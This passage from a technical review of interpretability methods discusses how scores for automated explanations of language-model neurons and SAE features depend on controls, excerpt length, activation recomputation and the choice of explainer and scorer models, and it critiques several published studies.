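The score also depends on the explainer, the model that writes the explanations, and the simulator, the model that applies them. If the explainer, Mistral-7B, writes worse explanations for GPT-2 neurons, GPT-2 gets a lower score however specific its neurons are. Bai and Ma repeated the top-and-random scoring with a simulator ten times as large. CRATE's lead shrank from 3.4 points to 0.15 at two layers but hardly changed at six, going from 2.6 to 2.7. They give no random-only scores for the larger simulator.

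Bai and Ma's pictures of individual neurons seem to support the claim more directly, since the CRATE neurons show little activity on the random excerpts and the GPT-2 neurons show more. However, Bai and Ma chose cases in which CRATE did better. A direct test would be to take a random sample of neurons from each model, label where each neuron's concept appears in random excerpts, and count how often the neuron fires where it doesn't. Without such a test, the random-only scores show at most that explanations of CRATE neurons predict activity on ordinary text slightly better than explanations of GPT-2 neurons do.

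### Excerpts from every activation level

Sampling excerpts across activation levels addresses the bias towards the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues used it to compare explanations of more than 500 features. Explanations written from top examples were better than those written from a wider sample at rejecting excerpts that didn't activate the feature, but their accuracy on activating excerpts fell faster as the activations got weaker. A test on top excerpts alone would have missed this drop, and Paulo and colleagues criticise the usual practice of using such excerpts both to write and to score explanations.

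Activations can be divided into levels by number of firings or by activation value, and the two methods can give very different results. Deciles each contain a tenth of the firings, so drawing equally from each gives an unbiased estimate of recall over all firings. Bai and Ma's version of Anthropic's procedure instead divides the range of activations into 11 equal bands. Since most firings tend to be weak, drawing equally from these bands gives strong firings more weight than they have in ordinary text.

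The invented neuron from the first section has 8 on-concept firings with activations of about 10 and 40 off-concept firings with activations of about 1. Only two of the 11 bands would contain any firings. Taking two excerpts from each of those bands would make half the sample on-concept, so the estimated recall would be 0.50. Sampling by decile would give about 0.17, the correct value.

Results for each activation level are more informative than the average. If an explanation is accurate in the top deciles but fails in the bottom ones, the explainer may have missed part of the pattern, or the feature may fire on unrelated text when weakly active. Someone has to read the weak excerpts to find out which. If those excerpts have nothing in common, a longer explanation won't help much.

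Excerpts from every activation level activate the neuron, however many levels a test includes. The explanation "the word 'stop'" would be correct at all of them, so the test still needs excerpts that don't activate the neuron, preferably ones that resemble the activating text.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is an excerpt that doesn't activate the tested feature but that an overly broad explanation is likely to cover. For the "stop" feature, it could be a sentence about a bus stop. In an SAE, one way to find hard negatives is to look for features with decoder directions similar to the tested feature's. A feature's decoder direction is the vector it adds to the SAE's output when it fires, and features with similar directions often respond to related text. Good candidates are excerpts that activate one of these neighbouring features but not the tested one.

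EleutherAI tried this approach but put the results in an appendix because it did not fully account for features that activate together. They also suggest searching for text with an embedding close to that of the explanation, or replacing the activating words with synonyms that don't activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues, who used random non-activating text, write that the choice of non-activating examples still needs work.

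Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, scored the same explanations with both kinds of control. They trained SAEs on eight language models and randomly sampled 100 active features from each. A Qwen model and a Mistral model each wrote one-sentence explanations of features from strong and weak examples, and the other model judged whether the feature would fire on new excerpts. Each feature had up to 50 excerpts on which it fired, 50 random excerpts on which it was silent, and up to 50 on which it was silent but a feature with a similar decoder direction fired. The table gives the average AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

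| Model under study | Qwen explains: random | Qwen explains: hard | Mistral explains: random | Mistral explains: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
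| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |

Scores fall for every model. With Qwen's explanations, the average drops from 0.79 to 0.68, so the scorer ranks a control above an activating excerpt in about 32% of pairs instead of 21%. With Mistral's explanations, it drops from 0.76 to 0.68.

Some differences between models also disappear with hard negatives. With Qwen explaining, Gemma-2-9B scores 0.08 higher than GPT-2 when the controls are random, but the two are almost equal when the controls are hard negatives. Gemma's explanations may identify the general topic better without being any better at separating closely related text, so its higher score with random controls doesn't necessarily mean that its features are easier to explain.

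The choice of controls can change whether a method seems to work. Delisle and Tan propose training the SAE after removing the direction along which the model's activations vary most. They tested this on the 100 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. For GPT-2, with Mistral writing the explanations, the change raised the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.715 with random controls but lowered it from 0.629 to 0.619 with hard negatives. With Qwen writing the explanations, it improved both scores, and the hard-negative score rose from 0.411 to 0.633. They report confidence intervals only for the random controls, so the small decline may be noise, but the benefit is less certain than it would seem from the random controls alone.

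A good explanation can still score low on hard negatives, because large SAEs can split one concept into several features with nearly the same meaning, and no short explanation may be able to separate them. Hard negatives also can't show which firings an explanation misses, because the neuron doesn't fire on any of them. For example, the narrow explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" correctly excludes every hard negative, regardless of how many firings it misses.

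Hard negatives also don't show how often an explanation is wrong in ordinary text. The broad "stop" explanation has a specificity of 0 on hard negatives and 0.996 on random ones. In the whole corpus, it covers 500 excerpts and the feature fires on 100 of them, so the explanation's precision is 0.20. Calculating that precision from either specificity requires knowing how common each kind of excerpt is.

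### False alarms when a feature is rare

The scorer in the previous section, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.93, had a precision of only about 1.3% for a feature active in one excerpt in 1,000. With p as the share of excerpts that activate the feature, the general formula is:

precision = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

In 100,000 excerpts, 100 activate the feature and the scorer accepts 90 of them, but it also accepts 6,993 of the 99,900 silent ones.

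Raising the sensitivity to 1 would increase the precision to only 1.4%. To reach 50%, the scorer could accept at most 90 silent excerpts, which requires a specificity of about 0.9991. In the ICML 2025 version of their paper, Paulo and colleagues say that activating excerpts make up less than 0.01% of the text for each feature. If one in 10,000 excerpts were activating, the same scorer would have a precision of 0.13%.

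Showing that a specificity is this high takes a lot of random text. If a scorer correctly rejects all of 100 random controls, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3% (the upper 95% confidence bound). At that rate, its precision would be about 3% for a feature active in one excerpt in 1,000. To establish a specificity of 0.9991 at the same confidence, the scorer would have to reject more than 3,300 controls without an error.

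Some of these false alarms may come from scoring errors rather than a flawed explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, were wrong 13% of the time when judging whether an image contained a concept. If one image in 1,000 contains the concept, raters with that error rate would produce roughly 150 false positives for every true positive, even if the explanation were perfect.

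Several ratings of each image help, but a majority vote doesn't account for how rare the concept is, so Oikarinen and colleagues combine the ratings using Bayes' rule. If they assume that 1% of images contain the concept, three "yes" ratings out of three give a 75% probability that an image contains it, while two out of three give only 6%, although a majority vote would count both as a definite yes.

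### Correcting for the mix of excerpts

Researchers can use hard negatives and still estimate precision for ordinary text if they know how common each kind of excerpt is. In the "stop" corpus, a researcher could test 50 activating excerpts, 50 silent ones that contain "stop" and 50 others, then scale the results up to the 100, 400 and 99,500 excerpts in those groups. With the broad explanation, a perfect scorer accepts everything in the first two groups and nothing in the third, so the estimated precision is 100/500 = 0.20, which matches the precision for the full corpus.

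However, the third group needs many more than 50 excerpts. If the scorer wrongly accepted one of the 50, the researcher would scale this up to 1,990 false alarms and estimate a precision of 0.04. Hard negatives test for a particular mistake, so they work best alongside a large random sample, which puts an upper bound on the number of other false alarms.

Oikarinen and colleagues used a more general version of this correction called importance sampling. They wanted to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of a concept across a whole image collection, but labelling every image would have cost about $600 per explanation. A small random sample would often have contained no examples of the concept, so they used a cheap model to guess which images contained it and sampled images with a probability that depended on both the guess and the neuron's activation. They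 then weighted each image to cancel out the oversampling.

This method selects hard negatives without a separate search. Suppose an on-off neuron and a concept each occur in one image in 1,000. An image that contains the concept but doesn't activate the neuron is then about 500 times as likely to be chosen as an image that does neither. The same is true of an image that activates the neuron but doesn't contain the concept. This assumes the low-compute model guesses correctly. A poor guess would leave out many of the images that matter most.

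In their preprint, Oikarinen and colleagues found that the method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as random sampling for the same accuracy. In the conference version, it needed about one-thirteenth as many. Both figures are for neurons in image models. Like this method, top-and-random scoring oversamples strong activations, but it does not use weights to correct for this, so its score does not estimate the correlation on ordinary text.

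## Choosing the length and context of excerpts

OpenAI uses excerpts of 64 tokens, Paulo and colleagues use 32, and Anthropic's procedure uses eight or nine. The same neuron can score quite differently at these lengths, for reasons that have little to do with how specific it is.

### What length changes

Longer excerpts put more silent tokens into the correlation. Ten excerpts, five of which contain one firing each, have 75 silent tokens at eight tokens per excerpt and 635 at 64. If the simulator predicts all five firings but also predicts a firing at 4% of the silent tokens, it makes three false alarms in the short excerpts and about 25 in the long ones. The correlation then falls from 0.77 to 0.40, although the simulator's error rate is the same. If it instead makes no false alarms but misses one of the five firings, the correlation is 0.89 at both lengths.

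Long excerpts test overly broad explanations more strictly because they contain more tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire, and these act as additional controls. In top-activating excerpts, these tokens are probably better controls than random text because they come from the same passage as the tokens on which the neuron fires. A score of 0.3 on eight-token excerpts is therefore a weaker result than 0.3 on 64-token excerpts.

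Excerpt length also limits how much context the scorer can read. Bricken and colleagues found features that respond to the word "the" in mathematical writing. An eight-token excerpt around such a "the" may contain no mathematics. A simulator with the correct explanation would then predict no firing and receive a lower score. Short excerpts are enough for features that depend on a nearby word, like the one that fires on "stop" after "don't".

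The third effect is on the number of firings in each excerpt. The table assumes a neuron that fires on each token independently with probability 1%. Real firings tend to cluster, so the figures are rough.

| | 8 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a random excerpt contains a firing | 8% | 47% |
| Chance that it contains two or more | 0.3% | 13% |
| Chance that five random excerpts contain at least one | 33% | 96% |

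A random-only correlation will usually be undefined for this neuron if the excerpts are short. Long excerpts more often contain several firings, which helps the explainer identify what the firings have in common.

A neuron's measured specificity depends on excerpt length if researchers count excerpts rather than tokens, because a longer excerpt gives the neuron more chances to fire. Suppose a neuron fires on 0.1% of the tokens in text that does not contain its concept, independently for each token. Its specificity is then 0.99 with eight-token excerpts, 0.94 with 64-token excerpts and 0.77 with 256-token excerpts. Two neurons' specificities are therefore comparable only if the excerpts had the same length or the researchers counted tokens.

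### Anthropic's short excerpts

Anthropic's code is not public, so Bai and Ma built their version of its procedure on OpenAI's code.

| | OpenAI, top-and-random | Anthropic, as Bai and Ma rebuilt it |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpt length | 64 tokens | 8 tokens |
| Excerpts for the explainer | 5 top | 15 top, 5 random, 22 from bands of activation strength |
| Excerpts for the simulator | 5 top, 5 random | 10 top, 5 random, 22 from the bands, 10 top cut to 3 tokens |
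| Tokens in the correlation | 640 | 326 |
| Share of those tokens from random excerpts | 50% | 12% |

The three-token fragments test whether the explanation still works with almost no context. If a fragment keeps its activation from the full text, this part of the test favours explanations that name only a word over those that also name its context.

Bai and Ma's short-excerpt scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's published ones because Anthropic's original method differs in several ways. Bricken and colleagues used 60 excerpts of nine tokens each, which gave 540 predictions per feature, and took half of the excerpts from across the range of activation strengths. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks instead of values, so a few very strong firings have less influence. They also weighted the excerpts to correct for oversampling text on which the feature fires,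 a step that Bai and Ma do not describe. When the simulator predicted the same value everywhere, usually zero, they set the score to zero.

Bricken and colleagues said they sampled across activation strengths because sparse features don't activate on most random text, so a mix of top and random excerpts mainly tests whether the simulator can distinguish large activations from zero. Bai and Ma repeat this remark as a strength of Anthropic's procedure, but Bricken and colleagues were describing a limitation of OpenAI's. Bai and Ma also justify the short excerpts by saying that a simulator can locate isolated firings more easily in them. They acknowledge that this biases the score towards units that fire rarely.

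### How the ranking changes

This bias matters when researchers compare neurons with SAE features, because the features fire much less often. Bai and Ma trained SAEs on the one-, two- and three-layer versions of GPT-2 and of CRATE, their model with sparsity built in. Nearly 99% of the SAE activations for GPT-2 were zero. The table gives average scores over the six layers of the three models, as correlations multiplied by 100.

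| | Top-and-random, 64 tokens | Random-only, 64 tokens | Anthropic-style, 8 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 neurons | 4.7 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| GPT-2 SAE features | 6.0 | 2.5 | 16.7 |
| CRATE neurons | 7.9 | 7.3 | 11.1 |
| CRATE SAE features | 6.2 | not reported | 16.9 |

On the long excerpts, GPT-2's SAE features score about as well as its neurons and worse than CRATE's neurons. On the short excerpts, the SAE features score much higher than both. A researcher who used only the long excerpts would therefore conclude that building sparsity into the model works better than adding an SAE afterwards, although the short excerpts suggest the opposite.

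Bai and Ma report the effect of the SAEs as gains. For GPT-2, the gain is 6.5 on the top-and-random score and 38.1 on the short-excerpt score. For CRATE, the figures are −10.2 and 34.8. Read as changes in the average score, these numbers make no sense, since CRATE's neurons average only 7.9 on the top-and-random score and its SAE features still score above zero at every layer. They turn out to be sums over the six layers. Adding up the layer scores reproduces both CRATE figures exactly, and dividing by six gives a loss of 1.7 points per layer on the long excerpts and a gain of 5.8 on the short ones. The same sum for GPT-2's top-and-random score gives 8.2, not the printed 6.5, so one of those numbers is probably an error. (The 16.7 in the table relies on the printed gain of 38.1, because Bai and Ma show the short-excerpt scores of GPT-2's features only as a graph.)

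Bai and Ma infer from CRATE's smaller gains that its representations were closer to optimal to begin with. The short-excerpt scores are weak evidence for this. With SAEs, the two models score almost the same, at 16.7 and 16.9, and their gains differ by about half a point per layer. CRATE's neurons started 0.7 points ahead, which is enough to account for that difference.

The loss on the long excerpts is harder to interpret. CRATE having nothing left to gain can't be the whole explanation, because the same SAE features do worse than CRATE's neurons on one score and much better on the other. Bai and Ma attribute the low long-excerpt scores of GPT-2's features to their sparsity. This fits the calculation above, in which a constant false-alarm rate lowers the score more when a unit fires on a smaller share of tokens. If they are right, the long-excerpt score partly measures how often a unit fires.

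Bai and Ma also worry that SAEs may not scale, because the short-excerpt scores of GPT-2's SAE features fall in later layers while those of CRATE's neurons stay steady. But the scores of CRATE's SAE features fall similarly, from 19.3 in the first layer of the three-layer model to 11.6 in the last, so the decline seems to come from the SAEs rather than from GPT-2.

### Separating length from sampling

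This result can't be attributed to excerpt length alone, because the two procedures differ in almost everything else too. The short-excerpt version gives the explainer 42 excerpts instead of five, including some in which the unit fires weakly or not at all. The mix of text in the test also changes. For a unit that fires once in every non-random excerpt, firings make up 0.8% of the tokens in the long-excerpt test and about 13% in the short-excerpt test.

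One SAE feature in GPT-2 shows how hard it is to separate these causes. With long excerpts, the explainer described it as responding to months, or the word "Bank", followed by a year, and the explanation scored 0.14. With short excerpts, it described the feature as responding to dates with both a month and a day, and the explanation scored 0.25. The four short top-activating excerpts that Bai and Ma print all contain such a date. One of the two long ones does too, but most of that excerpt is about topological groups. Shorter excerpts may have helped by removing this distracting text, or the explainer may have needed more than five examples.

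To isolate length, a researcher would keep the unit, the firings and the explanation the same and change only how much text surrounds each firing. Three conditions would be enough to separate the effect of silent tokens from that of context:

| Text the simulator reads | Tokens in the correlation |
|---|---|
| 64 tokens | All 64 |
| 64 tokens | 8 tokens that include the firing |
| The same 8 tokens | All 8 |

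The first two conditions use the same predictions, so any difference between them comes from the silent tokens in the correlation. The last two compare predictions for the same tokens, so any difference between them comes from the context the simulator could read. For the random excerpts, the eight tokens would be any consecutive eight of the 64. The position of the firing should vary from stretch to stretch, because otherwise a simulator could do well by always guessing the middle.

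Running the test twice, once with explanations from the long versions of the excerpts and once with explanations from the short versions, would also show how length affects the explainer. The design needs only two simulator runs per explanation, so it takes less compute than training new SAEs.

There is little published evidence on the effect of excerpt length alone. Paulo and colleagues found that slightly changing the size of the excerpts shown to the explainer made little difference to their scores. This suggests that the choice between, say, 32 and 40 tokens may matter little, but it doesn't settle the choice between eight and 64. The finding also may not apply to scores based on a correlation over all tokens, because they used fuzzing, detection and embedding scores instead.

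They expect their 32-token excerpts to work badly for features that depend on longer stretches of text. The main obstacle to using longer excerpts is cost. Their explainer reads 40 examples, or 1,280 tokens in total, which would cover only five examples of 256 tokens each. They would have to show fewer examples or pay for a stronger explainer, and they leave such features for later work.

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found lower scores on 64-token excerpts than on 17-token ones, but the longer set also contained a larger share of random text. When Chen joined the 17-token excerpts into passages of about 74 tokens, the average score hardly changed. This suggests that length alone was not the main cause of the drop, although the peaks in the joined passages were still in predictable places.

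### Recomputing activations on a cropped excerpt

So far we have assumed that researchers run the model on long texts, record the activations and then cut out excerpts, so the length of an excerpt doesn't affect its activations. If they instead run the model again on a short excerpt, the activations can change, because each one depends on the text before the token as well as on the token itself.

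Excerpts can leave out earlier text that a feature depends on. For example, a feature for "the" in mathematical writing may stop firing once the mathematics is gone. Chen found a much larger error with a different cause. Chen took excerpts, mostly 17 tokens long, from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores SAE features with their activations and explanations. Chen recomputed the activations with the same model, GPT-2 small, and the same SAE. For each feature, Chen correlated the new activations with the stored ones, and the median correlation was only 0.082.

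Adding the beginning-of-sequence token, a special marker that many pipelines put before the first word of a text, raised the median correlation to 0.978.

The marker matters because it normally occupies the first position, which receives a lot of attention from later tokens and develops an extremely large vector in the transformer's residual stream. Without the marker, the first real word takes this position, and an SAE trained on texts with the marker produces misleadingly high activations for that word. In Chen's test, the first word's vector was 29.4 times as long as the median for the other tokens, and the word received a median of 84% of the SAE's total activation.

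One wrong activation in a 17-token excerpt can bring a Pearson correlation close to zero. If a feature's true activation is 10 on the ninth token and 0 on the rest, and the recomputed activations match except for a false 100 on the first token, the correlation between the two is 0.04.

Chen confirmed the cause by leaving the marker out again and ignoring the first position, which brought the median correlation back to 0.985. Losing the earlier text seems to have mattered little for these features. On the joined passages, where Neuronpedia and Chen ran the model on the same text, the correlation with the marker was 0.999. The difference between 0.999 and 0.978 is probably about how much cropping lowered the correlation. However, a median can hide individual features that need a long context, and the stored excerpts usually kept eight tokens before the peak.

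This error would seriously distort a measurement of specificity. A feature with a false activation on the first word appears to fire on every excerpt, including all the controls, so its measured specificity would be close to zero. If researchers also used the recomputed activations to choose top-activating excerpts, they would select texts by their first word. The problem is worse with short excerpts, where the affected token is one in eight instead of one in 64.

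The safest approach is to record activations on long texts that begin with the marker and cut the excerpts afterwards. Paulo and colleagues ran their models on 256 tokens at a time, starting with the marker, before cutting 32-token excerpts. For the Gemma models, they discarded the activations on the marker because the SAEs had not been trained on them. It is still worth checking whether the software adds the marker. According to Chen, the version of Paulo and colleagues' delphi library tested in 2026 does not.

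When researchers record activations before cutting the excerpts, the model reads more text than the scorer does, so the scorer may fail to predict a firing because its cause lies outside the excerpt. Recomputing activations on the excerpt with the marker in place would remove this mismatch, but the test would then measure how the neuron behaves on fragments. Recorded activations are the better choice because specificity is about ordinary text, and a researcher can show the scorer more text when context seems to matter.

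The length of the original run also affects which features fire at all. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B with texts of 1,024 tokens. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 15% of the features never fired with runs of 256 tokens, compared with 5% with runs of 1,024. Changing the corpus had an even larger effect, and only 1% never fired on the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, even with runs of 256 tokens. A feature that never fires has no top-activating excerpts to explain, and its neuron specificity is 1.00 for any concept, so studies should report how many such features they left out.

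## Choosing the models that write and score the explanation

Even with the same excerpts and activations, a neuron's score depends on two language models, the explainer and the scorer. A low score suggests that the neuron is unspecific only if no short description fits it. The score can also be low because the explainer missed a clear pattern or the scorer misapplied a good description.

### Separating the causes of a low score

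A researcher can separate these causes by changing one model at a time while keeping the neuron and the excerpts the same. Having a person describe the neuron from the excerpts the explainer saw also helps. The table gives invented scores for a neuron whose explanation first scored 0.2.

| Cause | Explainer's text, usual scorer | Person's text, usual scorer | Explainer's text, better scorer | Person's text, better scorer |
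|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer missed the pattern | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Scorer misapplied the text | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| No short description fits | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Even four low scores don't prove that the neuron is unspecific, because the person and the explainer may have missed the same pattern. Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but no simple description covers the text that activates it. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance.

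In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to sort failures by cause for all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 9B. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours reading excerpts, explanations from three explainers, and the explanations' scores. They labelled some features by hand, and a classifier extended their labels to the rest. 45% to 51% of the features were labelled as well explained, and most of the others as having excerpts that share no pattern. Only 5% to 9% of all features were labelled as having a pattern that the explainers had missed.

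If these figures are right, better explainers would raise the scores of few low-scoring features. But each researcher gave a final label by hand to only about 100 features, and the classifier was unreliable. Kim and colleagues compared both sets of labels with a reference set that one of them prepared with help from a language model. The average F1 across categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the hand labels and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. Among failures due to either a missed pattern or the absence of one, missed patterns account for 19% to 31% in the hand labels and 10% to 16% after the classifier extended them. The hand-labelled features were not a random sample, so neither range is a good estimate for the whole SAE. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that features with several meanings, or with a clear effect only on the output, may need their own category.

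### Stronger explainers and human writers

In 2023, OpenAI reported that more capable explainer models got higher average scores, but that even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores also improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's activations on them. Generating counterexamples is one way to find hard negatives. Most explanations still scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's average score as 0.151.

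Paulo and colleagues later compared explainer and scorer models on SAE features. Llama 3.1 70B normally filled both roles, and they replaced it in one role at a time. The table gives median scores.

| Change | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 70B writes and scores) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 8B writes | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
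| A person writes | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Llama 8B scores | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

Using the small Llama model either to write or to score the explanation lowers the fuzzing score by 0.06, so a drop of that size could come from either one. The small model's fuzzing and detection results are identical in the two comparisons, including the quartiles. That may be a coincidence or a copying error, so the test is worth repeating before relying on either result.

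The yes-or-no tests show almost no difference among the stronger writers. In simulation, explanations written by people still score 0.06 higher than Claude's. People may be better at naming the exact tokens on which a feature fires, which matters more for simulation scores than for detection scores. The human results cover only 100 features, and Paulo and colleagues note that they had not optimised their prompts for Claude. The models also date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about whether a current explainer would match a person.

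The choice of explainer affects scores much less than the choice of feature. With Llama 70B as both explainer and scorer, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores between 0.67 and 0.86. A researcher comparing two groups of features can therefore tolerate an imperfect explainer, as long as it is about equally imperfect for both groups. This condition can easily fail, because a weak explainer may do well on features that respond to one word and badly on features that depend on context, which would make the contextual features look less specific than they are.

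### What the explainer reads

The layout of the prompt matters mainly for weaker explainers. Lee and colleagues tried four alternatives to OpenAI's layout. One was the plain list of high-activation tokens that raised GPT-3.5's scores. The others put brackets around those tokens in the text, combined the brackets with the list, or added the activation values as well. With GPT-3.5, the layout with the most information improved the score least, to 0.109 compared with 0.125 for the plain list. With GPT-4, none of the four differed significantly from OpenAI's layout.

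Choi and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o-mini wrote better descriptions when the prompt highlighted tokens instead of giving a number for each one. One worked example in the prompt gave better results than several, and asking the model to reason step by step lowered the scores. In Paulo and colleagues' tests with Llama 70B, step-by-step reasoning left the median fuzzing score at 0.76 and lowered the embedding score from 0.68 to 0.65. Showing 40 excerpts instead of ten raised the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, but with 60 excerpts it was 0.73.

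Which excerpts the explainer reads can matter more than how many. The choice can raise or lower an individual feature's score by a large amount, though the average effect looks small. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.72 for explanations written from top excerpts and 0.74 for those written from excerpts across a spread of activation levels.

One feature fires on text about buffers and cushions, but also on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. The explainer described a buffer that separates or protects things when it was given the top excerpts, and the detection score was 0.74. When it was given a wider sample, it also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", and the score was 0.93. Another feature fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers. The top excerpts led to a good explanation, with a detection score of 0.89, but the wider sample led to a vague one about words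 near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

When measuring neuron specificity, it makes sense to collect both an explanation written from top excerpts and one written from excerpts at all activation levels. The first describes the concept that dominates the strongest activations, and testing it on weaker ones shows how often the neuron fires on something else. The second can be broad enough to include those other firings, which hides them. However, the narrower explanation can also mislead. The buffer feature often fires on text unrelated to buffers, but nearly all of its firings may follow a simple spelling pattern. When the two explanations differ, a researcher should read the weaker excerpts before deciding that the neuron is unspecific.

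### Ranking many candidate descriptions

A single explanation is a poor sample of what an explainer model can produce. Choi and colleagues at Transluce asked GPT-4o-mini for several descriptions of the same neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used the same scorer for each. A description about "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. A researcher who had asked for only one description could easily have concluded that the neuron had no clear pattern.

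Their method uses this variation in four steps.

1. **Write many candidates.** GPT-4o-mini reads 10 to 20 top-activating excerpts and writes 50 descriptions. The excerpts and the worked example vary from one attempt to the next, to make the descriptions more diverse.
2. **Rank them.** A simulator predicts activations on 20 other top-activating excerpts and five random ones, and the description with the highest correlation wins.
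3. **Train a better explainer.** The researchers fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the winning descriptions of 2,000 neurons, so that it tends to write such descriptions directly.
4. **Describe every neuron.** The fine-tuned explainer writes 25 candidates for each description, and the simulator again picks the best.

A large prompted simulator would be too slow to rank so many candidates, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict a whole number from 0 to 10 at each token. Fine-tuning also removed the need for worked examples and placeholders in the prompt. They trained the model in two rounds, first on randomly chosen descriptions and then on the best ones that the first version selected.

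The original GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 candidate explanations to match the best of 50 from the fine-tuned version. Choi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama explainer on descriptions that the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote for 8,000 neurons. The Llama explainer scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, but they used GPT-4o-mini for their published database because it was faster for them to run.

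The database covers all 458,752 neurons in the model's feed-forward layers. Writing the descriptions cost $15,951 and simulation cost $5,174, which together come to about $0.046 per neuron. Each neuron has two descriptions because activations in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative. For one neuron, the most positive activations occur on text about the east coast and the Eastern Sierra, and the most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest. Counting large activations of either sign as firing would make this neuron look less specific than it is in either direction, so each direction should be measured separately.

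To compare the descriptions with human ones, Choi and colleagues had four people describe a few neurons. The person whose descriptions scored highest, one of the paper's authors, then described 100 neurons. This person could test descriptions on the simulator and revise them, and tried about three per neuron. The final scores come from excerpts that were not used to write, revise or rank the descriptions.

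| Scorer | Automated | Human | Neurons on which automated scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 70B with OpenAI's simulation prompt | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

Changing the scorer moved the average score for automated descriptions by 0.23, almost four times the gap between the automated and human descriptions. The difference between 0.61 and OpenAI's earlier average of 0.151 therefore reflects a different scorer, different excerpts and a different model under study, as well as better descriptions. It doesn't show that Llama's neurons are four times as easy to explain as GPT-2's.

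The automated lead is also less clear than it looks from the 0.61. The fine-tuned scorer had learned from descriptions by a similar explainer, which may have put the human's wording at a disadvantage. With the untuned scorer, the lead shrinks from 0.06 to 0.04 but is still statistically significant. The explainer also had 25 attempts at each neuron, while the person had three. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the whole method, including its ranking, than for the model being better than a person at spotting patterns. This may partly explain why the result differs from OpenAI's finding with GPT-4.

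Choosing the highest-scoring description also tends to overstate its score. If 25 equally good descriptions had scores with random errors of standard deviation 0.02, the highest score would be about 0.04 too high on average. Choi and colleagues checked 100 neurons on new excerpts and found an average difference of 0.04 from the scores used for ranking. This difference is small, but it could matter when comparing two methods that ranked different numbers of candidates.

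The mix of excerpts in the ranking is a more serious problem for measuring specificity. With 20 top-activating excerpts and only five random ones, a description that is somewhat too broad will rarely lose points. Choi and colleagues concluded from pilot experiments with their descriptions that the method needs a score based on precision. They also saw "bible" neurons fire on text unrelated to the Bible. Adding hard negatives and weaker excerpts to the ranking would help catch both problems without a new explainer.

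### One description or several

If a neuron has several meanings, even a perfect explainer must either describe one of them or give a vague description that covers them all, unless it lists them. Suppose a neuron fires on 100 excerpts, of which 40 contain dates, 35 prices and 25 page numbers. "Dates" has a precision of 1.00 but a recall of 0.40. "Numbers" has a recall of 1.00, but if 400 other excerpts contain numbers, its precision is 0.20. A list of all three meanings gets 1.00 on both.

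*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for writing such lists. GPT-4o drafts long explanations from the top-activating excerpts and splits them into separate conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and each group yields one description. GPT-4o then rewrites each description over up to five rounds, with eight candidates per round, using the scores of earlier versions as feedback.

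For the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of several layers, the method produced an average of between 4.5 and 5.5 descriptions per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These figures probably overstate how many meanings a typical neuron has, because neurons that fire often are less likely to be specific.

The descriptions can also overlap. Choi and colleagues' method described one Llama neuron as firing on the names of certain US cities, often in connection with a university. For the same neuron, Liu and colleagues' method produced three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Rolla is one of the university towns in the original description, and the third description covers all of those towns. This looks more like one concept at three levels of generality than three meanings, so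 counting descriptions would make the neuron seem less specific than it may be.

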